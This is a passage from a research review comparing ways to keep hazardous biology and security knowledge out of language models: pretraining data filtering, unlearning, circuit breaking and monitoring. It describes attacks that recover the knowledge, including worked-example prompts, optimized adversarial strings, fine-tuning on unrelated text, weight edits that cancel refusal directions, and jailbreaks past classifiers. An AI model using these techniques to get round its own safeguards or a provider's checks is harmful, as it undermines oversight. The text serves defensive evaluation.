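O'Brien and colleagues did not train these models to chat, so their tests record only which answer a model prefers. Rathi and Radford also looked at written answers. They trained their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, to chat, then gave them health questions that people often search for and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the replies. Models trained with token filtering did about four times worse than an unfiltered model on relevance and coherence, and ten times worse on correctness. Filtering whole documents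 had a milder effect. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance, but their replies to ordinary instructions were not much worse than the unfiltered model's. Medicine is only a proxy for hazardous knowledge, but these results show that filtering affects more than multiple-choice scores.

### Worked examples and optimized prompts

In the simplest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried, the attacker puts 16 other questions, each with its correct answer, before the real one. Anyone with an account can do this. Under this attack, the filtered models still revealed less hazardous knowledge than the unfiltered model, but more than the circuit-broken models.

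Sixteen answered questions can hardly teach a model virology, but they can show it what correct answers tend to look like. The filtered models did hold up better in the Cloze format, which gives no options to compare. O'Brien and colleagues suspect something similar in another of their attacks, which altered the models' activations and raised multiple-choice scores but not Cloze scores. Part of the apparent weakness of filtering may therefore come from the multiple-choice format. Applying circuit breaking to the filtered models made them robust to the worked examples and left their other scores about the same.

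An optimized prompt takes more work to produce, because software has to search for a string of tokens, often meaningless to a human reader, that makes correct answers more probable when added to a question. O'Brien and colleagues used a method called greedy coordinate gradient to find one string that works on many questions. On average, the filtered models resisted this attack better than the circuit-broken ones, although adding latent adversarial training to circuit breaking helped against some prompt attacks.

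The search depends on gradients, which an attacker can compute only with the weights. Someone using a hosted model would have to find a string on another model and hope it also worked on the hosted one. Results from optimized prompts therefore probably overstate the risk from an ordinary user, but they help show what the weights contain.

Earlier tests had found that RMU withstood optimized prompts, but *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* adapted the search to unlearned models. Using only six questions from WMDP-Bio, it found a single string that, placed at the start of the prompt, raised an RMU model's score on the benchmark from 29.9% to 53.9%. The model had scored 64.4% before unlearning, so the string recovered about 70% of the loss. Unlearning offered no clear advantage over refusal training against this attack. When the same original model was instead trained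 to refuse questions on the subject, an optimized string raised its score from 27.9% to 49.0%.

A meaningless string contains no biology, so any knowledge it recovered was already in the weights. Some of the 24 recovered points may reflect a restored ability to exploit clues, because the researchers used the full benchmark, which includes many guessable questions. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that RMU had erased the subject. Its implications for hosted models are less clear, since the attack assumed access to the weights and RMU's developers had intended the method for models that users can only query. Work by Doshi and Stickland, which the same paper cites, is more relevant to that setting because they used only prompts, including worked examples, and recovered a moderate amount of knowledge from a model treated with RMU.

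### Knowledge and willingness

Filtering held up reasonably well in these tests because the questions ask for facts. O'Brien and colleagues got a different result with two 1.7-billion-parameter models made by Maini and colleagues. One had trained on ordinary text, the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and both had gone through safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested them on 250 harmful requests, and another model graded how far each answer complied and how useful it was. When the prompt contained examples of a model complying with such requests, the filtered model was substantially easier to manipulate than the unfiltered one, though circuit breaking protected both.

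O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, and fails for propensities such as rudeness or readiness to obey. A model can pick up a propensity from a few examples in the prompt, but it cannot deduce the properties of a particular virus from them. The researchers warn that the two models are small and may not represent current systems. If the distinction holds, a developer who filters out virology still needs another way to make the model refuse dangerous requests.

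### Questions with the answer supplied

A prompt can also contain the hazardous knowledge itself. This happens routinely when a model searches the web for its users or reads documents they upload.

O'Brien and colleagues built their open-book test from the 1,000 abstracts from papers in the WMDP-Bio forget data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each abstract and told it not to make the correct answer the longest. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. A closed-book version leaves out the abstract.

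Filtered models performed well on the open-book version because they could still understand the abstract, which supplied the facts they lacked. Models with circuit breaking, with or without filtering, resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. This is the clearest advantage of circuit breaking in the comparison. It follows from the training objective, which applies whenever the model processes forget text, whether it is recalling the text or reading it from the prompt.

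No model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the open-book questions. Circuit breaking had kept the models from using the abstract, but fine-tuning undid it. Filtering did not protect them either, because it had never stopped a model from using information in the prompt. The attack requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning service, so a user limited to prompts cannot carry it out.

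Other unlearning methods also impair a model's ability to use facts in its prompt. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on biographies of invented authors, which no model could have seen in pretraining. They taught the biographies to two models, of 2 and 8 billion parameters, then unlearned 5% of the biographies and asked about those authors with and without the relevant fact in the prompt. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1. With the fact supplied, the two models treated with RMU scored 0.00 and 0.05, often producing strings of repeated syllables. Those treated with UNDIAL, which trains the model towards altered answers instead of penalizing the original ones, scored 0.82 and 0.97, but UNDIAL was less effective at making the models forget.

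Peng and colleagues regard this damage as a fault, because their concern is harmless material such as copyrighted books and personal records. A user who pastes in their own record expects the model to be able to read it. They repaired the fault by adding a third term to the unlearning objective:

C = KL( p(· | q, c) ‖ p₀(· | q, c) )

Here q is a question, c is the text supplied with it, p is the unlearned model's distribution over answers and p₀ is the original model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the difference between them increases. When the text is present, keeping C small makes the model answer as it did before unlearning. Adding this term raised RMU's scores with the text to 0.99 and 0.97, while its scores without the text stayed at 0.01. In one example the model could also use a paraphrase of the fact and a passage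 from which it had to infer the answer. Longer and noisier passages lowered the scores, but the term still helped.

With post-training unlearning, a developer can choose whether the model will use supplied texts about the removed subject. A developer worried about such texts would leave the extra term out, while one whose legitimate users need to discuss their own documents might include it. Filtering does not offer this choice unless the developer adds something like circuit breaking.

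### The argument from supplied context

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that removing knowledge cannot by itself prevent a capable model from being misused. They claim that an attacker can write a prompt that makes the model behave much as it did before the knowledge was removed. This would hold even if the removal were perfect, because a perfectly unlearned model is equivalent to one that never trained on the knowledge, and such a model can still learn it from a prompt. The argument therefore applies to data filtering as much as to unlearning.

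They illustrate this with a model that knows simple properties such as ears, eyes, a tail, size, stripes and galloping. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If the developer removes the concept of a tiger, the model must still know about size and stripes to recognise zebras. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing size and stripes as well would prevent this, but the model could then no longer recognise zebras. Similarly, a developer who wants a model to help with school chemistry has to leave in much of what someone would need to work out a dangerous recipe.

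Shumailov and colleagues argue from examples and report no experiment. The open-book results support the simplest part of their argument, since filtered models did use hazardous text when they were given it. The tiger example goes further, because the user supplies only a definition and the model must still have enough of the underlying knowledge to work out the rest. The strong filter also removed a good deal of ordinary biology, which may have included some of that knowledge. The open-book test can't show whether it did, because every answer was already in the abstract.

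O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the text can read it without the model. This argument is strongest for looking up a single fact. The open-book questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so the filtered models' high scores show that they can read, but not that they would help someone who could read the abstract themselves. The questions may have been harder than intended, though, because Claude was instructed to write challenging, doctoral-level questions that would take solid background knowledge even with the paper at hand. If many of them did, the models' success would be more worrying, because the models would have been doing some of an expert's work.

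The reply is weaker when the task involves many texts. Someone with fifty technical papers and no training in the field may not know which ones matter, how their findings fit together or where they contradict each other. A model that could work this out would help, even though the person already had every document. Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge, which can consist of particular facts, and capability, which arises from combining many facts, often across fields. A harmful capability may emerge from facts that are each harmless. Barez and colleagues expect models to be able to rebuild some removed capabilities by combining such facts.

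A model without background in virology may be bad at synthesizing fifty virology papers, which would favour filtering. None of these experiments settles this, because the open-book test pairs each question with one abstract, and Peng and colleagues leave collections of documents and long conversations to future work. The models were also small by current standards. A more capable model would probably learn more from what it reads, so this argument for filtering is likely to weaken as models improve.

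### A database for trusted users

A hosted provider can benefit from a filtered model's ability to use supplied text. Dual-use knowledge by definition has legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers and security professionals. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep this knowledge out of the weights and in a separate database that the model can search only for trusted users. Everyone would use the same weights, and the provider could grant or withdraw access to the database without retraining. Someone who stole only the weights would not get the database.

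A circuit-broken model would suit this arrangement poorly because it would fail to interpret the papers it retrieved. Developers could serve trusted users in other ways. Roland and colleagues propose switching on extra modules for them. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes the option of deriving two versions from one training run, one with the restricted capability and one without.

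The database restricts only what the provider supplies. An untrusted user can still paste a published paper into the filtered model's prompt. Restricting the database is therefore most useful for material that is hard to find or assemble, and the provider still has to check what users paste in. It also works only while the provider controls the only copy of the model, because anyone can attach their own database once the weights are public.

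### What monitoring adds

A provider that screens requests and answers can also run a classifier on the model's activations in between. Developers largely agree that these defences should not be fully trusted. O'Brien and colleagues expect input classifiers to make prompt attacks succeed much less often without stopping them all, and Rathi and Radford note that people have found jailbreaks that need few resources even for models protected in this way.

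Under hosted access, monitoring helps with the main weakness of data filtering, which is that a filtered model can still use hazardous text it is given. An attacker has to put that text in the prompt or have the model fetch it, and either way it passes through the provider's systems, where a classifier can look for it. Removal also helps when a jailbreak gets past the classifier, because the model has less hazardous knowledge to reveal.

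Classifiers have more trouble with requests that contain nothing obviously hazardous. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that providers need content filtering whatever they remove from the model, but doubt that filtering can be complete. Whether a request is dangerous may depend on its context, and an attacker can divide a task into harmless-looking parts. A user can also describe a forbidden thing by its properties without naming it. Even a refusal may reveal which of several approaches is dangerous.

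Removing knowledge could also make a model worse at protecting itself. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations. Rathi and Radford found some evidence against a related worry, that ignorance makes refusal harder to teach. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Medical questions are fairly easy to recognise, though, and a model may need the filtered knowledge to recognise a disguised step in a dangerous project. A provider can give that job to a separate classifier that still has the knowledge, but only while the provider controls how people use the model.

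A fine-tuning service weakens these protections. According to Barez and colleagues, fine-tuning on even a small amount of harmless, unrelated text can bring back unlearned knowledge, so a provider cannot rely on screening uploaded examples for suspicious content.

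## Fine-tuning tests of models unlearned after training

When Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024, they reported that fine-tuning the unlearned model on the whole forget set brought the hazardous knowledge back. That alone does not show that the knowledge had survived in the weights, because a model that knew nothing about virology could also learn some from a large collection of virology papers. Three studies from the same year therefore fine-tuned unlearned models on text that did not contain the answers to the test questions.

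### Loosely related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on text that was related to the removed subject but didn't answer the test questions. For hazardous knowledge, they used general background that a GPT model had written from public articles. They then asked the model 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. Zephyr 7B, an open model, averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after unlearning by gradient ascent, and 5.2 after it was then fine-tuned on the background text. Two other unlearning methods gave similar results.

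The grades reflect how relevant and useful a reply looks, so a fluent reply with wrong details could score well. The results on RMU were also weaker. Hu and colleagues could easily restore the model's multiple-choice answers but could not get it to complete sentences on the subject. Recovery was much less effective when they did not know which layer RMU had altered.

An experiment with harmless data suggests why fine-tuning on related text restores unlearned knowledge. Most unlearning objectives lower the probability of each token given the tokens before it, but leave the associations between tokens in place. Hu and colleagues had Llama 2 7B memorise lists of common first names in which "Mark" followed "Anthony", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on lists that ended at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". After 17 steps, the model produced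 the pair in every test if the original data had contained it seven times, in 23% of tests if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. Less closely related text restored the pair less often, in 20% of tests with English women's names and 9% with gibberish.

Facts that often appear together in a model's training data therefore tend to return together. This is a problem for unlearning a science, where the same terms occur side by side in thousands of papers. It does not establish whether an isolated fact would return.

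### A handful of unrelated examples

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes tests with text even further from the removed subject. The researchers compared three treatments of Zephyr 7B: RMU, refusal training, and Negative Preference Optimization (NPO). NPO resembles gradient ascent but multiplies each update by

w = 2σ(β log(p/p₀))

where p is the probability that the model now gives to a forget text, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start p equals p₀ and w is 1. With β at 1, w falls to about 0.02 once the text is a hundred times less likely than before, so training largely stops before it wrecks the model. For refusal training, the researchers used Direct Preference Optimization, which rewards the model for preferring a refusal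 to the correct answer.

They then fine-tuned each model on ten passages from the retain data, which may include ordinary biology but by definition excludes the material to be removed. The table shows scores on WMDP-Bio, where the model without unlearning scored 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain passages | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
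| Fine-tuning on 5 forget passages | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Cancelling directions in the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

Fine-tuning on ten passages reversed 92% of the drop in score caused by RMU, compared with 80% for refusal training and 66% for NPO. Fine-tuning on a thousand passages restored the original score for all three. The ten-passage attack lowered scores on MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, by less than two percentage points, so it left the model's general ability nearly unchanged.

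Ten passages from outside the forget data cannot have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions on hazardous biology. New learning is an even less plausible explanation for the last row of the table. In that test, the researchers deleted the weights that seemed responsible for the drop in hazardous knowledge, 0.9% of the total for RMU. The score rose by 24 points, although deleting weights cannot teach a model biology. Guessable questions may account for some of the recovered points in every row, but a model that had lost its knowledge of the subject should not have returned almost exactly to its old score.

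NPO was the most resistant to fine-tuning, which the researchers take as a sign of deeper unlearning. It also lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it by only one point. General damage to the model probably doesn't fully explain NPO's resistance, because refusal training lowered the score further, to 49.7%, and was easier to undo.

### The split-facts test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that allows much more fine-tuning without teaching the model the answers.

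1. The original model knows a set of facts, and the developer tries to remove all of them.
2. The facts are independent, so that someone who knows most of them cannot work out the others.
3. The tester divides the facts at random into a training set T and a held-out set V, fine-tunes the unlearned model on T alone, and questions it on V.
4. Training on T can make the model answer this kind of question again, because unlearning acted on T and V alike. It cannot supply the facts in V.
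5. If the model now answers questions on V correctly, the answers must still have been in its weights.

Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed when the unlearned weights contain no information about it. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but it could have been founded in 1949, and a model in that world would have learned and then unlearned the other date. If unlearning removes the date, nobody could tell from the final weights which of the two worlds the model came from. Formally, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where I is the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y. Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so accuracy on V serves as a practical substitute.

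They used 785 four-option questions on each subject, split into five equal parts, with four for T (628 questions) and one for V (157). Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same training. Suppose the original model answers 110 of the 157 questions in V correctly after training on T. The unlearned model answers 47 correctly before this training, not far above the 39 expected from guessing, and 97 after it. The recovery rate is 97/110, or 88%.

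This ratio somewhat overstates the attacker's success because it counts lucky guesses. A model with no knowledge left would still have a recovery rate of 39/110, or 35%. Subtracting the 39 lucky guesses from both numbers gives 58/71, or 82%, which would still mean that most of the knowledge had survived.

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent on the forget data combined with ordinary training on retain data, and training on false answers. They tested three kinds of knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU, and WMDP questions on biology and computer security. So that the methods had to remove facts and not just a question format, they unlearned plain sentences and tested with multiple choice. They considered only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on retained knowledge. The recovery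 rate was at least 88% in every case.

When Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the dates so strongly that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, training on T still brought back most of the held-out dates. The need to preserve other knowledge therefore does not explain why RMU failed to remove them.

### What could undermine the inference

Feng, Xu and colleagues object in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning put substantial new information into the model. The split-facts test avoids this only to the extent that the facts are independent. Those in the original WMDP were not, because some questions were near-duplicates and others tested a common skill. Deeb and Roger filtered its 3,260 questions on biology and computer security down to 785. They also grouped MMLU's subjects into ten broad categories and put each category entirely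 in T or V, so that a fact in one set was unlikely to reveal a fact in the other.

The facts must also be hard to infer from what the model is supposed to retain. One of the dates is 1975, the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. A model that retains the year of Franco's death and the fact that Juan Carlos succeeded him could infer the date. A few such questions would raise the score of a model that truly no longer stored the dates, but they could hardly restore it to near its old level.

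Clues in the wording are a more serious problem for the WMDP results. A model could learn from 628 worked examples to pick the longest option, which is often correct, without recovering any knowledge of biology. Removing near-duplicates would not prevent this. The questions about dates are better evidence because their four answer options are all years and look much alike, and recovery on them was just as strong.

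Deeb and Roger could check independence directly on a fourth dataset of randomly generated names and years of birth. They trained a model that had never seen these birthdays on T, and its best score on V was 31.2%. The excess over 25% may be partly luck, since they tried several training settings and reported the best result. Either way, it is far too small to explain the recovery in the other tests.

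The birthdays were also the one clear exception to the main finding. Deeb and Roger taught them to the model by fine-tuning, then had it unlearn them. Training on T recovered most of the birthdays after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so those two methods seem to have removed most of what the model had learned. An earlier version of the study reported recovery in this case too, but its data gave a few names two different birthdays. The result changed when Deeb and Roger corrected the error after a reviewer's question.

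This exception makes the main result more credible, because the test does not find hidden knowledge in every case. It also suggests that knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning is easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Many unlearning studies use invented facts, such as the fictitious authors in TOFU, a 2024 benchmark by Maini, Feng and colleagues. These studies may therefore make a method look more thorough than it would be on real virology.

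The test is less reliable for showing that knowledge has been removed. If a method hid every fact separately, in a different part of the network, training on T would reveal T and leave V hidden. To see how much this matters, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew was hiding knowledge. They taught it birthdays by training the first half of its layers and unlearned some of them by training the second half, while also training it to keep giving other people's birthdays. Its accuracy was 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the others. Training on T raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 83%. The test can therefore detect fairly selective hiding, although Deeb and Roger doubt how far this artificial case applies to others.

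### Changing the minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents a method meant to pass the split-facts test. It starts with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a model's activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. A few of these directions, the dominant components, account for most of the variation. RMU and other existing methods make most of their changes along these components, where fine-tuning often reverses more than 90% of the change.

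*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers an approximate formula for the share of the change along component k that fine-tuning has reversed after T steps:

1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the variance along the component and c is a constant. Suppose c σₖ² is 0.5 for a dominant component. Ten steps then reverse over 99% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of that variance, the same ten steps reverse about 5%. The formula assumes that the network responds to small changes in its weights in a roughly linear way, which is at best an approximation.

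The proposed method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before it computes the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor ones. The researchers added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains each MLP's output to be orthogonal to its original output. They also combined it with an earlier technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which filters dominant directions out of the gradient rather than the activations. The table gives their results for biology with Llama 3.1 8B.

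| Treatment | MMLU | Biology after unlearning | Biology after training on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 46.5% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| RMU + CIR | 63.7% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 63.5% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.3% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
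| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The best combination still scores near chance after the attack and loses almost no general ability, a far better result than any in 2024. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, though. MCU on its own lowers the biology score after the attack by only about one point. Adding it to MLP Breaking and CIR lowers the score by another three points, or at most about five answers on a held-out set of fewer than 157 questions. Still, MCU lowered the score in all six comparisons in which the researchers added it to CIR, across biology, computer security and dates. In computer security, the best combination scored 31.6% after the attack, compared with 57.6% for the original model.

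Passing this knowledge test does not establish that the knowledge is gone. According to the researchers' analysis, dominant components carry what many texts have in common, and minor ones carry what is specific to each text. A method that works through the minor components may therefore disturb each fact differently, and Deeb and Roger warn that their test can miss facts that are hidden separately. The low scores could mean that the facts are absent, or that the model still suppresses them and training on some no longer recovers the others. The difference may not matter for an attacker who has a few hundred related questions to train on, but it would matter for one who found another way to recover the facts. The researchers leave jailbreaks for later work.

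### Defences against malicious fine-tuning

Other research aims to make a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning. Most of these defences protect refusal, so tests of them measure whether a tampered model complies with harmful requests and provide little evidence of what hazardous knowledge it retains.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these tests in *TamperBench*. They used nine attacks on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had added defences. The attacks included fine-tuning on harmless data, fine-tuning on harmful data and altering the activations. For each pair of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates replies from 0 to 1 for compliance,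 specificity and how convincing they are. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93.

Without the limit on lost ability, fine-tuning could make Qwen3-8B look very harmful while its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with dangerous requests but probably can't give much useful help. For the same reason, a high StrongREJECT score cannot show that a model has hazardous knowledge, since a confident and specific reply may be wrong. Hossain and colleagues state that they studied defences that rely on refusal, not defences that rely on missing knowledge.

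A model treated with TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, did slightly better than the other defended models. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 below the undefended model's, but TAR had cut its MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and the other added defences generally failed to reduce harmfulness after tampering.

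Defences often look better when the attack is short. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against an attack limited to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. On Qwen3-8B, Booster lowered harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness still ended at 0.82 or higher for every defence they tuned this way. They cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers of such defences often claim resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while independent testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred.

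Other attacks need no fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and SEAM, a defence designed so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's general abilities. They edited the weights to cancel the activation direction associated with refusal. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, this raised the share of harmful replies from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR. These figures count a request as successful if any of 96 variants of the edit worked. With a single variant chosen beforehand on other requests, the share still reached 58% for SEAM but only 6% for TAR.

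Kuo and colleagues conclude that such defences leave harmful knowledge from pretraining in the model, where an attacker can reach it without teaching the model anything. Their experiment does not measure that knowledge, because the judge decided only whether a reply was harmful. Their conclusion fits the split-facts results, but neither kind of test can replace the other. Removing the refusals from a model that never learned virology makes it compliant without teaching it virology, and a model that has lost its knowledge of virology may be just as willing as before to help with other harmful tasks.

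Deeb and Roger applied their split test to a model protected by RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to the model's representations of harmful text to make fine-tuning harder. After a longer search for good fine-tuning settings, they reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the unprotected model.

### Suppression, absence and the missing baseline

These experiments strongly suggest that RMU and similar methods suppress facts learned in pretraining rather than remove them. The strongest evidence is the recovery of held-out dates in Deeb and Roger's test, because the fine-tuning data could not have supplied those dates and the answer options offer few clues. The evidence is weaker for NPO, which the few-example attacks only partly undid, and unsettled for CIR and MCU.

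This kind of suppression gives little protection once the weights are public. An attacker in position 4 needs little computing power and no corpus on the subject. A hosted model is also vulnerable if customers can fine-tune it.

None of these tests can prove that a model lacks the hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that even the speed of relearning is hard to interpret by itself. If a model relearns a subject in 500 steps, we can't tell whether that is fast unless we know how many steps a model that had never learned the subject would need. Unlearning experiments that start from a finished public model have no such model for comparison, and the only sure way to get one is to train it from scratch without the hazardous text.

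## Fine-tuning tests of models trained from scratch

A team that trains its own models can supply the missing baseline, a model trained on data with the subject filtered out. The team also trains a model on the full data, applies an unlearning method to it, and then fine-tunes both models on the same text. If the unlearned model regains the subject much sooner than the filtered model learns it, the most likely reason is that unlearning left most of the knowledge in place.

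Every comparison of models trained from scratch requires at least one extra training run, so the models are small. Most have a billion parameters or fewer, and the largest have 6.9 billion. But the researchers know what text each model was trained on, and they can test unlearning, localized deletion and filtering against the same attacker, who has the weights.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

An attacker in position 4 has the weights but no corpus on the subject. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this attacker by fine-tuning their 6.9-billion-parameter models on WikiText, using the same settings as in their attack with biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without latent adversarial training. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not improve.

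The filtered models act as a control. If fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles had raised scores for an unrelated reason, such as making models better at multiple-choice questions, the filtered models should have improved too, but they didn't. The circuit-broken models must therefore still have had the biology in their weights, and a little ordinary training was enough to bring it out. This is probably the cleanest experiment on whether knowledge is suppressed or absent, because the models share an architecture and a training budget.

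The result also matters because organizations routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents. A hospital that fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on its case notes could restore the hazardous knowledge without intending to or noticing.

### Fine-tuning on the subject itself

An attacker in position 5 can teach the model the subject, so we should expect some recovery whatever the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues gave this attacker the 24,453 documents of the WMDP-Bio forget set. The attack made two passes through them, totalling 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran it four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice training only low-rank adapters. Mixing in ordinary text did not make the attack stronger.

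The filtered models resisted fine-tuning attacks better than any of the others. O'Brien and colleagues put the filtered models' advantage over post-training safeguards at more than tenfold, since attackers have undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps at most. The team's own attack used more steps and more distinct examples than any in the ten earlier studies they compared it with, all of which tested models with at least a billion parameters.

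The attacker had almost ideal text for fine-tuning, because the benchmark's question writers had drawn on papers in the forget set. That makes the filtered models' resistance more impressive. But the unfiltered model was not very good at the subject. The researchers stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full benchmark, and it led the filtered models by only eight to twelve percentage points on the two stricter subsets. Filtering would remove more knowledge from a stronger model, which would leave an attacker more to recover.

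Shilov and colleagues measured the recovery budget directly. They trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, a corpus of 3.7 billion tokens, of which about 137 million (3.7%) came from biology articles. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, while the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. The attacker fine-tuned on half biology and half other subjects until the loss on biology matched that of a model trained on the full corpus. The last column of the table divides the number of biology tokens used in the attack by the 137 million in the original corpus.

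| Treatment | Steps to recover | Biology tokens | Share of the original biology text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 9% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

To catch up with the ordinary model, the filtered models needed well over half as much biology data as it had originally trained on, which is what one would expect if they lacked the knowledge. After Shilov and colleagues applied RMU to the model that had trained on everything, it needed less than a tenth as much to recover.

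SGTM resisted fine-tuning as well as the strict filter, and its loss on biology stayed higher for the first 150 steps. However, SGTM had left the model slightly worse at general knowledge than either filter had, and a generally weaker model might relearn anything more slowly. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that were about as weak in general knowledge as the SGTM model. In this comparison, the weakly filtered model recovered in about as many steps as the SGTM model.

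In that second comparison, SGTM's loss on biology fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, and then the two curves merged. Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM had removed some of the biology only superficially, but had removed a large part deeply enough that relearning stayed slow. On this evidence, localized deletion is about as durable as filtering, except for a small amount of knowledge that is only suppressed.

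Roland and colleagues tested their modular method, GRAM, with a much smaller attack. They fine-tuned their 800-million-parameter models on 512 sequences, or about half a million tokens, from each of the four restricted subjects, such as virology. They report the outcome as a compute ratio:

CR = s(ℓ) / s(ℓ₀)

Here ℓ is the treated model's loss on the subject and ℓ₀ is the final loss of an ordinary model trained on everything. The function s gives the training step at which the ordinary model reached a given loss. A ratio of 0.6 means the treated model is as good at virology as the ordinary model was 60% of the way through its training. For each attack, the researchers took the checkpoint with the lowest loss, so the ratio reflects the attacker's best result.

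The tests compared GRAM with filtering and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method based on entropy maximization. MaxEnt produced a low ratio before the attack, but fine-tuning reversed most of the effect. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering. So did those of a simpler alternative, in which the researchers trained a model without any of the restricted subjects and then trained a separate low-rank adapter on each one. Without the adapters, that model is a filtered model, so its resistance is expected. GRAM's resistance is more informative because about half of the batches on each restricted subject had also changed its core weights.

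Half a million tokens is little more than 1% of the virology text in the training data. Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited and expect that more text or computing power would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models. The experiment distinguishes GRAM from shallow suppression but doesn't show how well GRAM would resist an attack on the scale of O'Brien's.

Roland and colleagues fine-tuned every model in a series from 50 million to 5 billion parameters on the same half-million tokens, and the larger models regained less of the removed knowledge. This is partly because larger models had more training data, while the amount of fine-tuning text stayed the same. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, with 1% of the data devoted to the four subjects, the fine-tuning text is about a fifth the size of the smallest model's virology text and only 0.2% the size of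 the largest model's. Larger models are harder to attack with a fixed supply of text, but this advantage may not hold against an attacker who can collect more.

Rathi and Radford filtered medical tokens out of the training data and report that their models were ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. Glarou and Jaggi later compared token filtering with document filtering, also on medicine. To make a model relearn the subject, an attacker needed more medical text after token filtering than after document filtering: 1.3 times as much for models with 113 million parameters and 2.2 times as much for models with about a billion. The gain at the largest size may be partly due to a change in settings, because the token filter removed 20% of all tokens at that size instead of 15%. Still, keeping the harmless parts of medical documents in the training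 data, as token filtering does, did not make medicine easier to relearn.

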